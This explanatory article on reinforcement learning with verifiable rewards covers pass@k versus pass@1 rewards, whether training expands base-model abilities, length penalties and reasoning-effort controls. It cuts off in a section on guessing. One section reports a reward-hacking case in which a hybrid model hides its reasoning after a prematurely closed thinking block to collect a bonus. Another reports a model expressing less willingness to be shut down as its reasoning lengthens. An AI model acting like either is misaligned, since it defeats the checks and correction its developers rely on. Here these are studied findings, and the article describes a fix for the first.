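A suits a user who takes the first answer, and B suits one who can check answers and try again. On any one problem, a higher chance $p$ of answering correctly in a single attempt means a higher pass@k for every $k$, so average pass@k can fall only if $p$ has fallen on some problems. At large $k$, the drop comes from problems the model used to solve occasionally. If $p$ falls from 0.02 to 0 on one problem, pass@1 on that problem falls by 0.02, but pass@256 falls by about 0.99.

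Evaluators do not know $p$. They draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ responses would include at least one of them:

$$\rho(n,c,k)=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

### How a pass@1 reward concentrates probability

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight responses will contain no correct response and so provide no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters the model needs for the hard one.

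Suppose a model can use two methods but cannot identify which one a problem needs. Only the common method solves 90% of problems, and only the rare method solves the other 10%. If the model uses the common method with probability $x$, its pass@1 is $0.9x+0.1(1-x)=0.1+0.8x$, which is highest at $x=1$. The model then solves 90% of problems, however many attempts it makes. At $x=0.58$, its pass@1 is only 56%, but its pass@8 is 99.8%. Rewarding pass@1 removes the rare method because it works less often on average. A model that could identify which problems need the rare method would not face this trade-off.

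A pass@k reward changes the balance between problems. Differentiating the formula for pass@k gives

$$\nabla\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p .$$

Under a pass@1 reward the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 1 for every problem. For $k=8$ it depends strongly on difficulty:

| Chance of solving the problem, $p$ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight under pass@8 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 0.06 | below 0.00001 |

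Problems that the model solves less than about 26% of the time gain weight, and the rest lose weight. If the model has no chance of solving a problem ($p = 0$), neither reward helps.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses this weight to explain why training for pass@k can lower pass@1. On a single problem, the pass@1 and pass@k gradients always point in the same direction because the weight is never negative. They can conflict only after averaging over problems, when an update that helps the hard ones hurts the others. In the two-method example at $x=0.8$, the pass@1 gradient with respect to $x$ is $+0.8$. Under pass@8, the common problems have a weight of about 0.0001 and the rare ones about 1.68, so the gradient is $0.9\times0.0001-0.1\times1.68\approx-0.17$. The pass@8 update therefore lowers pass@1 by moving the model towards the rare method.

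### Base models catch up when they get enough attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. They gave both versions the same prompts and drew up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained versions did better with one response per problem, but the original versions generally overtook them with many. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 responses per problem.

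Their own training run shows how the gap developed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition-level problems from Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others. The figures are percentages.

| GRPO steps | Test pass@1 | Test pass@256 | Training pass@1 | Training pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 9.9 | 67.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 26.1 | 66.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 33.6 | 65.3 |
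| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 42.5 | 64.3 |

Most of the gain in test pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, while pass@256 fell by less than a point. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by another 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Pass@1 on the training problems rose by 16.4 points over the same steps, so part of the narrowing may come from training repeatedly on a small set of problems. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, training GRPO for 150 steps. Test pass@256 ended between 67.0 and 69.7, with three of the six slightly above the base model.

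They also listed which problems each model could solve. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one block of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved. By contrast, a model trained on reasoning traces from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every $k$. Those traces contain reasoning that the smaller model might never have sampled, whereas RLVR trains a model on its own responses.

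Yue and colleagues concluded from this that the reasoning of RLVR-trained models remains bounded by the base model. The pass@k curves support the narrower claim that these particular runs added few or no solvable problems. The further claim that the trained model's reasoning paths already existed in the base model rests partly on comparing the probabilities of responses to just two problems.

### Do lucky answers inflate the base model's score?

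Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1024 of 64%. A model that writes nonsense and then guesses can look capable if evaluators check only the answer.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this problem and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, with success rates below 5%. On GSM8K, they found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems the base model had solved, and for 23 of 25 for the trained model. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. Base models also caught up in programming, where a guess almost never passes every unit test.

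Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reached a different result by checking reasoning on a much larger scale. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8B model judged each trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to $K=1024$ on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 result is more convincing because that exam took place after the base model's training data ended.

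The advantage was less apparent on the easier MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model soon found valid solutions. It was absent on Minerva, which includes many physics problems unlike those in the training data. Wen and colleagues explain the AIME results with a theorem. Because GRPO reinforces reasoning that tends to end in right answers, a model's reasoning should improve on its training problems as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The theorem does not imply that the model will solve problems it never solved before.

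The two studies differ in model size and method of checking, and neither settles the question. The hand checks cover only a few AIME problems, while an automatic judge may reject a base model's rough or incomplete working even when the idea is sound. Results also depend on the prompt. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) switched off a model's thinking mode and tested it on 50 hard problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered 48% of them correctly at least once but produced valid reasoning for only 16%. Training raised the share with valid reasoning substantially in this setting, but did not expand coverage beyond what the original model achieved with thinking mode on. Some gains in CoT-Pass@K may therefore come from eliciting habits the base model already has.

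### Does longer or more varied training produce new skills?

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) offered another reply in *ProRL*. They suspected that earlier experiments had covered a single subject and stopped before the model could explore, so they trained a 1.5B model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. *Steepest Paths First* summarises their result as lasting pass@k gains, though Wen and colleagues note that *ProRL* also acknowledges some losses in pass@k. Yue and colleagues saw coverage shrink with more steps on 2,000 mathematics problems, so longer training alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the variety of tasks is a more plausible cause.

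Studies from 2026 show that coverage can rise during training. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied reinforcement learning directly to a trillion-parameter base model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1B model through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still interpret these gains as better use of existing knowledge, partly because the model's internal signals of a reasoning mistake became no clearer during training.

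A survey of released models found less expansion. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 models, from 1.5B to 32B, with the reasoning models they had started from. It divided each change in pass@1 on physics and mathematics into three parts: finishing within the token limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Almost all the gains came from the first two. In a sample of problems that only the trained model had solved, nine in ten of the human-confirmed new steps also appeared somewhere in the starting model's responses. Because a model can fail eight times on a problem it is able to solve, even the small gains in the third part may overstate how much training expanded the range of solvable problems.

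It is hard to know what a released base model has already learned, so some researchers built artificial tasks. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) invented four symbolic systems, such as arithmetic on enciphered numbers. They used GRPO to train small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. After training, the models could solve 22.6% of the problems that the base models had failed in all 128 attempts, counting a problem as solvable if the success rate was at least 12.5%. The average success rate on these newly solvable problems was 60%.

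Their explanation is that success probabilities multiply. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes five steps with probability $0.3^5\approx0.0024$, and raising the rate to 70% per step gives $0.7^5\approx0.17$. Reinforcement learning can thus make a long problem solvable without rewarding a solution to it. Whether the ability counts as new depends on how many attempts the original model is allowed. With $p=0.0024$, the chance of at least one success is about 27% in 128 attempts and 92% in 1,024. The same training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, so one run can produce both gains and losses in coverage.

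*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) used a stricter cutoff. Its test problems required shortcuts, and the base model solved none of those at the two hardest of five levels, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. This is the strongest evidence here that training can reach solutions the base model would practically never produce, though it comes from an artificial task with 16 problems per level.

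Reinforcement learning may teach a model to combine skills only if the model has already seen some examples of combining them. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve algebra problems through supervised fine-tuning, then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. Models that knew every component improved only if their fine-tuning had also included some two-part chains. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with a 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had. The finding is compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues if their general-purpose models already knew how to carry an intermediate result forward.

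The base model's training history may explain much of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled the training data at each stage. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pre-training had covered the task lightly and the new problems were just beyond the model's ability. School and competition mathematics is common in pre-training text, so Yue and colleagues tested where gains were least likely. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K when applied directly to a pre-training checkpoint, but raised only pass@1 when applied after supervised fine-tuning.

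A pass@1 reward tends to narrow the range of problems a model can solve when training runs are long and use a few familiar problems. It can widen that range when the model is partly competent at a less familiar task. In 2026, language models also proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Trained systems can therefore reach results that nobody had written down, but these proofs don't show how much the reward contributed, because larger models, better data and heavy computation at test time also helped.

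### Rewarding the best of several attempts

If users will make several attempts anyway, a developer can train for that directly. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derived a reward for each of $n$ responses whose average effect is exactly the pass@k gradient:

$$r_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct,}\\[2mm] \dfrac{k}{n}\,\rho(n-1,\,c,\,k-1) & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

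A wrong response earns credit for the sets in which another response succeeds. The model learns from the difference in credit between correct and wrong responses. With $n=16$ and $k=8$, the only correct response in a group earns 0.27 more than each wrong one. If eight responses are correct, each earns 0.0001 more, so training does almost nothing to improve the model further on that problem. The experiments used a version of this reward with less random variation.

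For pass@k training, Chen and colleagues first drew sets of $k$ responses at random, then instead calculated the average over all possible sets, which removes the noise of drawing them. They kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the setting they plotted, the total size of the advantages peaks for problems that the model solves 25% of the time, compared with 50% under ordinary training. Accuracy fell when they gave credit to 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong responses at random, so rewarding some wrong answers does not by itself explain the benefit of pass@k training. The model's wrong answers became more varied under pass@k training, while their variety stayed flat under pass@1 training.

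The next table compares models trained for pass@1 with models trained for pass@k. Walder and Karkhanis used $k=8$ in training and measured the last column with 8 attempts, or 16 for ARC-AGI-1. This benchmark is a set of abstract visual puzzles, and they used only the easy ones.

| Study | Model and test | First-answer accuracy (%) | Accuracy over several attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, MATH | 22.2 → 20.7 | 37.1 → 42.6 |
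| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 51.2 → 48.6 | 55.4 → 59.0 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, programming | 37.7 → 35.8 | 55.1 → 65.6 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Llama3.1-8B, programming | 67.4 → 63.6 | 71.1 → 76.8 |
| Walder and Karkhanis | Gemma2-9B, ARC-AGI-1 | 2.0 → 26.7 | 8.2 → 44.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, logic puzzles | 12.9 → 17.9 | 21.3 → 29.8 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B, logic puzzles | 45.2 → 44.5 | 56.0 → 57.4 |

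The pass@k reward lowers first-answer accuracy by 0.7 to 3.8 points where ordinary training already works, but raises it where ordinary training stalls. On the ARC puzzles, Gemma2-9B solved 12% of the training problems at least once during the run when trained for pass@1, compared with 84% when trained for pass@8. Training cannot reinforce a solution the model never finds, so the broader search helps even users who want one answer. However, the extra weight on hard problems cannot make the model learn all of them. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports problems that stay unlearned even though the model sometimes earns a reward on them.

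Developers can avoid most of the tradeoff by changing the reward partway through training. Walder and Karkhanis trained with $k=8$ for 1,500 steps and then $k=1$, and ended with better scores at every larger $k$ and no loss of pass@1. Chen and colleagues also followed pass@k training with pass@1 training. Their 7B model's first-answer accuracy on the puzzles reached 30.8%, compared with 12.9% from pass@1 training alone. Much of the gain came from ciphers, where accuracy went from 1.2% to 96.9%. The 32B model, which had learned the ciphers under either reward, gained only 1.6 points overall. The additional round of training may account for some of these gains, but the pattern fits the ARC result: exploring first helps most when a model would otherwise get stuck.

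### Rewarding an improvement on the first attempt

A pass@k reward treats attempts as independent, although a model can also look back at its first answer and revise it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) trained for this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, with a method called SCoRe. The model answered, received an instruction to find and fix any errors, and answered again. If the two answers earned $r_1$ and $r_2$, the reward for the second was in essence

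$$r_2+\alpha\,(r_2-r_1).$$

A right second answer earns a reward of $1+\alpha$ if the first answer was wrong, but only 1 if the first was also right. On its own, this bonus would reward the model for getting its first answer wrong. The trainers therefore began with a stage that kept first answers close to the base model's, and later rewarded the first answer too.

Before SCoRe training, revising its answers lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH from 52.6% to 41.4%. After training, revision raised accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. A run trained on single answers reached 61.8% at the first attempt and dropped to 59.4% on revision, so learning to revise lowered first-answer accuracy by about two points relative to single-answer training. Long chains of thought have since made a separate second attempt less necessary, because models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero already check and correct their work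 before they answer.

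## What happens when the reward depends on the length of the reasoning?

A model that checks and corrects its work within one chain of thought uses many tokens, and each one takes computation and keeps the user waiting. Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, saw responses lengthen much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did, but the long traces took a lot of computation in training and in use, and people often did not like them.

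On easy questions, much of this length is wasted, a problem researchers call overthinking. In an example from *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 1.5B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces had to simplify the fraction 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) and add the result's numerator and denominator. It wrote 1,342 tokens of reasoning and then a 479-token solution. A version trained to skip the reasoning on easy questions reached the same answer, 142, in 579 tokens in total.

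### Limits, penalties and a worked example

The bluntest remedy is a hard token limit, but a correct answer just inside the limit still earns as much as one a tenth as long. Other rewards compare responses to the same question with each other. If response $i$ has $\ell_i$ tokens, and the shortest and longest responses in the group have $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$, Kimi Team calculate

$$\lambda_i = 0.5-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}.$$

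A correct response receives $\lambda_i$ as its length reward. A wrong response receives $\lambda_i$ if $\lambda_i$ is negative and 0 otherwise. The trainer multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds the result to the outcome reward. The table uses a weight of 0.2 for illustration.

| Response | Tokens | Length reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,000 | +0.5 | 1.1 |
| Right | 3,000 | 0 | 1.0 |
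| Wrong | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 5,000 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

The shorter right answer gets 0.1 more reward than the longer one. A short wrong answer can avoid a penalty but gets no bonus, so the model cannot gain a bonus by giving up early.

When every response to an easy question is correct, GRPO gives even a tiny length penalty as much effect as a difference in correctness. If a group contains only two responses, both right, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn rewards of 1.1 and 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.1 here, so their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as for a right and a wrong answer. Kimi Team also found that the penalty could slow early training, so they trained without it at first and switched it on later.

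Some length penalties apply only to correct answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests one by Arora and Zanette, which multiplies the reward for a correct answer by $1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)$. The variable $z$ is how many standard deviations longer the response is than the average correct response to the same question, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, a correct answer one standard deviation longer than average earns 0.85 and one that is one standard deviation shorter earns 0.95, while every wrong answer earns 0.

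Other methods adjust the length penalty to the difficulty of the question. ALP, which the same study tests, multiplies a fixed penalty per token by the share of attempts that succeed. A question solved in one attempt out of eight therefore carries an eighth of the per-token penalty of one that is always solved. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) scales the penalty on correct answers in a similar way, but applies it only when a response comes close to the maximum length. Responses that hit the maximum without finishing always receive the full penalty.

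Developers differ most over how to reward long wrong answers. The Kimi reward penalizes them. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) includes a setting where the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 at zero length to 0 at the maximum, while the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1. Under the second reward, a model that has not yet found a solution does better to keep looking, as long as it finishes within the limit, because exceeding it brings a penalty of 10.

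### Letting the user set the length

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the target into the question. They appended an instruction to think for a given number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000, and trained a 1.5B reasoning model with GRPO. If $n^*$ is the target and $n$ the actual length, the reward was

$$r=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,|n^*-n|.$$

They then trained a second version, L1-Max, that treats the target as a ceiling:

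$$r=\mathbf 1[\text{correct}]\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(n^*-n)+0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

With a target of 2,000 tokens and $\alpha=0.0003$ in both formulas, the rewards are as follows.

| Response | Exact target | Ceiling (L1-Max) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right, 3,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |

The exact version rewards the model for using 2,000 tokens when 2,000 are requested, even if 1,000 would be enough. A right answer that misses the requested length by more than 3,333 tokens scores less than a wrong answer of the requested length.

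The exact model's average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics and within 20–40% on other subjects. It scored about 1% below the same model trained without length targets, mainly because of the hard AIME problems. L1-Max matched that model's score, often with far fewer tokens. The model trained without length targets also had a 4,000-token limit during training, so the comparison does not measure how much accuracy either version lost relative to unrestricted reasoning.

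Training a model to meet a token budget works much better than imposing one afterwards. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20–25 points higher than budget forcing, which stops an ordinary trace at the limit, often mid-step. L1-Max also outperformed its non-reasoning counterpart at a similar length, averaging 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with about 720 tokens per problem, compared with 41.0% with about 750. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial model trained with both L1 rewards, first the exact-length reward for about 300 steps and then the maximum-length reward for about 100, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

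### What shorter reasoning costs on easy and hard problems

Gan and colleagues tested models that other teams had trained with length limits and penalties. In the next table, the starting model is DeepScaleR-1.5B, and the limits come from a method called ThinkPrune. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Original model | 4,000-token limit | 2,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 41.9 | 37.9 | 35.8 |
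| AIME 2025 | 30.6 | 28.8 | 26.9 |
| Olympiad | 42.9 | 42.3 | 42.9 |
| AMC23 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 69.9 |
| Minerva | 28.4 | 32.3 | 29.8 |
| Average tokens | 6,612 | 4,769 | 4,103 |

The losses are mainly on the two AIME exams, where the original model had used over 9,000 tokens per problem. The looser limit caused no loss on the easier AMC23. A fixed limit does not change the reward for short solutions but removes it for long ones, which hard problems are more likely to need.

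The penalty on correct answers had a different effect when Gan and colleagues tested it on the small R1-trained model. Compared with no penalty, a strong one cut average length from 9,456 to 6,039 tokens and accuracy from 38.2% to 33.2%. Accuracy fell by only 3 points on AIME 2024, where traces shrank by 29%, but by nearly 9 points on Minerva, where they shrank by 69%. One likely reason the penalty shortens traces less on hard problems is that the model seldom produces the correct answers it acts on. Accuracy thus depends on how much a penalty shortens the reasoning on each kind of problem as well as on how hard the problem is. *APR* (2026) adds that penalties on total length cannot distinguish redundant passages from necessary steps and may remove both.

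Moderate length penalties can improve accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares models trained with the same data and algorithm but different penalties. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with the best penalty, using about 6,600 tokens on average, compared with 19.5% and an average of over 12,000 tokens without a penalty. In many settings, on code as well as mathematics, accuracy rose with length to a peak, then levelled off or fell. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, since its run without a penalty matched or slightly beat its best penalized run.

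The study also measured mode accuracy, the share of problems on which a model's most frequent answer is correct. This kept rising with length, so the longest-reasoning models were not simply settling on worse answers. Suppose a model with medium-length reasoning gets one problem right in 70% of attempts and another in 20%, and most of its attempts at the second give the same wrong answer. With longer reasoning, it gets them right in 50% and 35% of attempts, and its wrong answers to the second vary enough that none is as common as the right one. Average accuracy falls from 45% to 42.5%, but the most frequent answer is now right on both problems. Long reasoning may therefore suit a user who takes a majority vote over several attempts, even where it makes the first answer less reliable.

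### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which a trained model does worse the longer it reasons. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that contains an apple, an orange and irrelevant statements about probabilities. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning traces grew longer. Models often considered the simple answer in their traces, then returned to the irrelevant details.

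In one variant, the questions imitated famous puzzles. One described the birthday paradox, in which a room of people probably includes two who share a birthday, and then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognised the paradox and tried to apply its solution. Adding more irrelevant text tended to raise accuracy, probably because it made the question look less like the famous puzzle.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Including 8 or 16 example students with their grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

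Longer reasoning also changed some of the models' answers about themselves. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness to be switched off in 60% of its responses with little reasoning and 47% with the most. For OpenAI's o3, the figure rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety-related tests showed no clear trend.

These results are compatible with the gains from long reasoning on hard mathematics. A model has much to gain from extra steps on AIME problems it cannot solve directly, but on tasks where it scores nearly 100% without reasoning, its accuracy can only stay level or fall. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks specifically to expose this decline, and did not find it on standard arithmetic collections, including GSM8K. Aggarwal and Welleck found that L1's accuracy on mathematics rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its reasoning length, with a weaker relationship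 on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

How researchers vary the length also matters. Gema and colleagues either asked for a particular amount of reasoning or sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length. In the ranked comparison, nobody sets the length, and an attempt that runs into difficulty may be both longer and more often wrong. When they ranked responses to logic puzzles, accuracy fell with length for all three models they discuss in detail. When they requested longer reasoning, Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, and most of o3's changes were within the margin of error. The drop in the ranked comparison may therefore partly reflect difficulty that made the reasoning longer. Opus 4's decline on the fruit questions is stronger evidence that longer reasoning harms accuracy, because it also appeared when the researchers requested a particular amount.

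*Lost in the Noise* (2026) used the ranking method to compare prompts with and without misleading material. Without misleading material, longer responses were more accurate on MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, and on a customer-service test, but less accurate on two other benchmarks. When the prompts included misleading material, longer responses were less accurate on all four. The ranking method has the same weakness here, but that weakness alone cannot explain why the relationship between length and accuracy reversed on MuSiQue and the customer-service test.

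### Models that pretend not to think

If reasoning helps only on some questions, a model could learn to choose when to use it. Several teams have trained hybrid models to do this by giving a larger reward for a correct answer without thinking. In the version that Gan and colleagues examined, a thinking response receives 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and a non-thinking response receives 2 if right and −1 if wrong. If the model answers directly with probability $p_N$ of being right, its average reward is $2p_N-(1-p_N)=3p_N-1$. If it thinks first, its average reward is its probability of being right, $p_T$. With $p_T=0.8$, answering directly gives a higher average reward if $p_N$ is above 0.6.

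The trainer, however, identifies the mode only by how the response begins. If the model closes the thinking block immediately, the response counts as non-thinking, even if thousands of tokens of reasoning follow. The model can therefore reason after closing the block and get both the accuracy of thinking and the higher reward. If its success rate is $p$ either way, reasoning after the block gives a higher average reward whenever $3p-1>p$, which means the model is right more than half the time. At $p=0.8$, the average reward is 0.8 for reasoning inside the block and 1.4 for reasoning after it.

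Gan and colleagues found this form of reward hacking in AutoThink, an earlier hybrid model. After the first stage of training, its "non-thinking" responses on AIME 2024 averaged 10,845 tokens and its thinking responses averaged 11,976. This was the extreme case, and the averages across five benchmarks were 5,876 and 9,712. Zhu and colleagues' thinking-leakage experiments showed similar drift under an ordinary outcome reward, so the bonus is not the only cause, but it adds an incentive for the model to hide its reasoning.

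One earlier remedy puts the same token limit on every non-thinking response. A limit that suits a competition problem leaves room to reason about a simple sum, while a limit that suits the sum is too short even for a plain solution to the competition problem. Gan and colleagues instead set a limit for each question. When the model does think, it ends with a solution that contains no further exploration. They take the average length of these solutions and double it:

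$$L_N=2\times\text{average length of the solution part after thinking}.$$

If three thinking responses to a question end in solutions of 400, 500 and 600 tokens, the limit for a non-thinking response is 1,000 tokens. A non-thinking response that exceeds it gets a reward of −2, whether it is right or wrong. If no thinking response is available, the limit is usually 1,000 tokens.

To test this, the team trained models with and without the limit. On three benchmarks, they then counted how often reflection words such as "Wait" appeared in responses labelled non-thinking.

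| Training step | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 0% |
| 300 | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| 500 | 94.2% | 5.1% |

Non-thinking responses from the final model averaged 837 tokens. A model could still fit a little reasoning within the doubled allowance or reason without using the telltale words, but it could no longer present a 10,000-token trace as a direct answer.

Training raised the 1.5B model's average accuracy from 37.0% to 41.0% and cut its average response length from 12,736 to 5,893 tokens. Learning when to skip thinking accounts for only part of this reduction. The model skipped thinking on 1.7% of AIME 2024 responses and 29.4% of AMC23 responses, and its thinking responses also became much shorter, averaging 6,736 tokens. The training limit of about 16,000 tokens probably contributed, since the starting model used more than that on a typical AIME problem. The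 trained 7B model skipped thinking more often, on 58.3% of Minerva responses.

### Training one model for several levels of effort

Many developers let users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning, with settings such as low, medium and high. The setting is usually included as text in the model's prompt, but a model needs training to follow it reliably. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the methods that developers of open-weight models have disclosed.

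| Model | Settings | Disclosed training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Thinking on or off | Supervised examples of both modes, then reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Off, medium, regular | Medium-effort examples from another model, then length-adjusted rewards |
| DeepSeek V4 | Off, high, max | A separate specialist for each mode, with its own length penalty and context window |
| Kimi K3 | Low, high, max | Specialists trained with different token budgets |
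| Inkling | A number from 0 up to 1 | A cost per token that depends on the requested effort |

Kimi K3's developers estimate a token budget for each problem. On simple checkable tasks, a response within the budget earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and any response over it earns −1. They train a max-effort specialist with a generous budget, then lower the budget for the high- and low-effort specialists. They repeat this for general tasks, general agents and coding agents, which gives nine specialists. They then distil all nine into the final model, which learns by writing its own responses and adjusting its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

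A tight budget can also leave a model unable to use extra tokens when it gets them. Training for Kimi K2.5, K3's predecessor, addressed this by alternating between a budget and the usual maximum length. The budget applied only to problems that the model already solved often enough. On an earlier Kimi model, this method reduced output by 25–30% with little change in benchmark scores.

Fixed token targets require a user to guess how much reasoning a problem needs. *E1* therefore trains a model to follow a relative level of effort, so that the length of its reasoning adapts to the problem even at the maximum setting. *SABER* keeps explicit budgets but assigns each training problem to a budget tier based on how many thinking tokens the original model used on it.

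Inkling, from the company Thinking Machines, comes closest to continuously adjustable reasoning effort. The developers state the desired effort in the system message and change the penalty per token to match, though they have not published the exact formula. The documentation page *Thinking effort* lists 0.3 as low and 0.9 as high, and cautions that a higher value does not guarantee a longer or more accurate response to every question.

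OpenAI has not disclosed how it trains its effort settings. Its open gpt-oss models take the effort level from the system prompt. Raschka suspects that OpenAI trains both these models and GPT-5.6 with a combination of supervised examples and length penalties. GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores rise with effort and then begin to level off, so the highest settings can cost much more for little extra accuracy.

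## Does a right-or-wrong reward teach models to guess?

A model that finishes reasoning without finding a solution can either guess or answer "I don't know". The outcome reward is 1 for a correct answer and usually 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring is a main reason language models keep producing plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations.

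### When a guess pays

Suppose a model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right. Under the outcome reward, giving that answer earns $p$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing pays whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold. The average score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

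which is positive only if $p>t$. With $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Chance that the answer is right | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, no penalty | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Average score, penalty of 3 | −2.8 | −1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Score for "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some false answers come from pre-training. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained on text will tend to make errors even if the text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the base model to state false dates for at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but right-or-wrong scoring discourages this. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday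 three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

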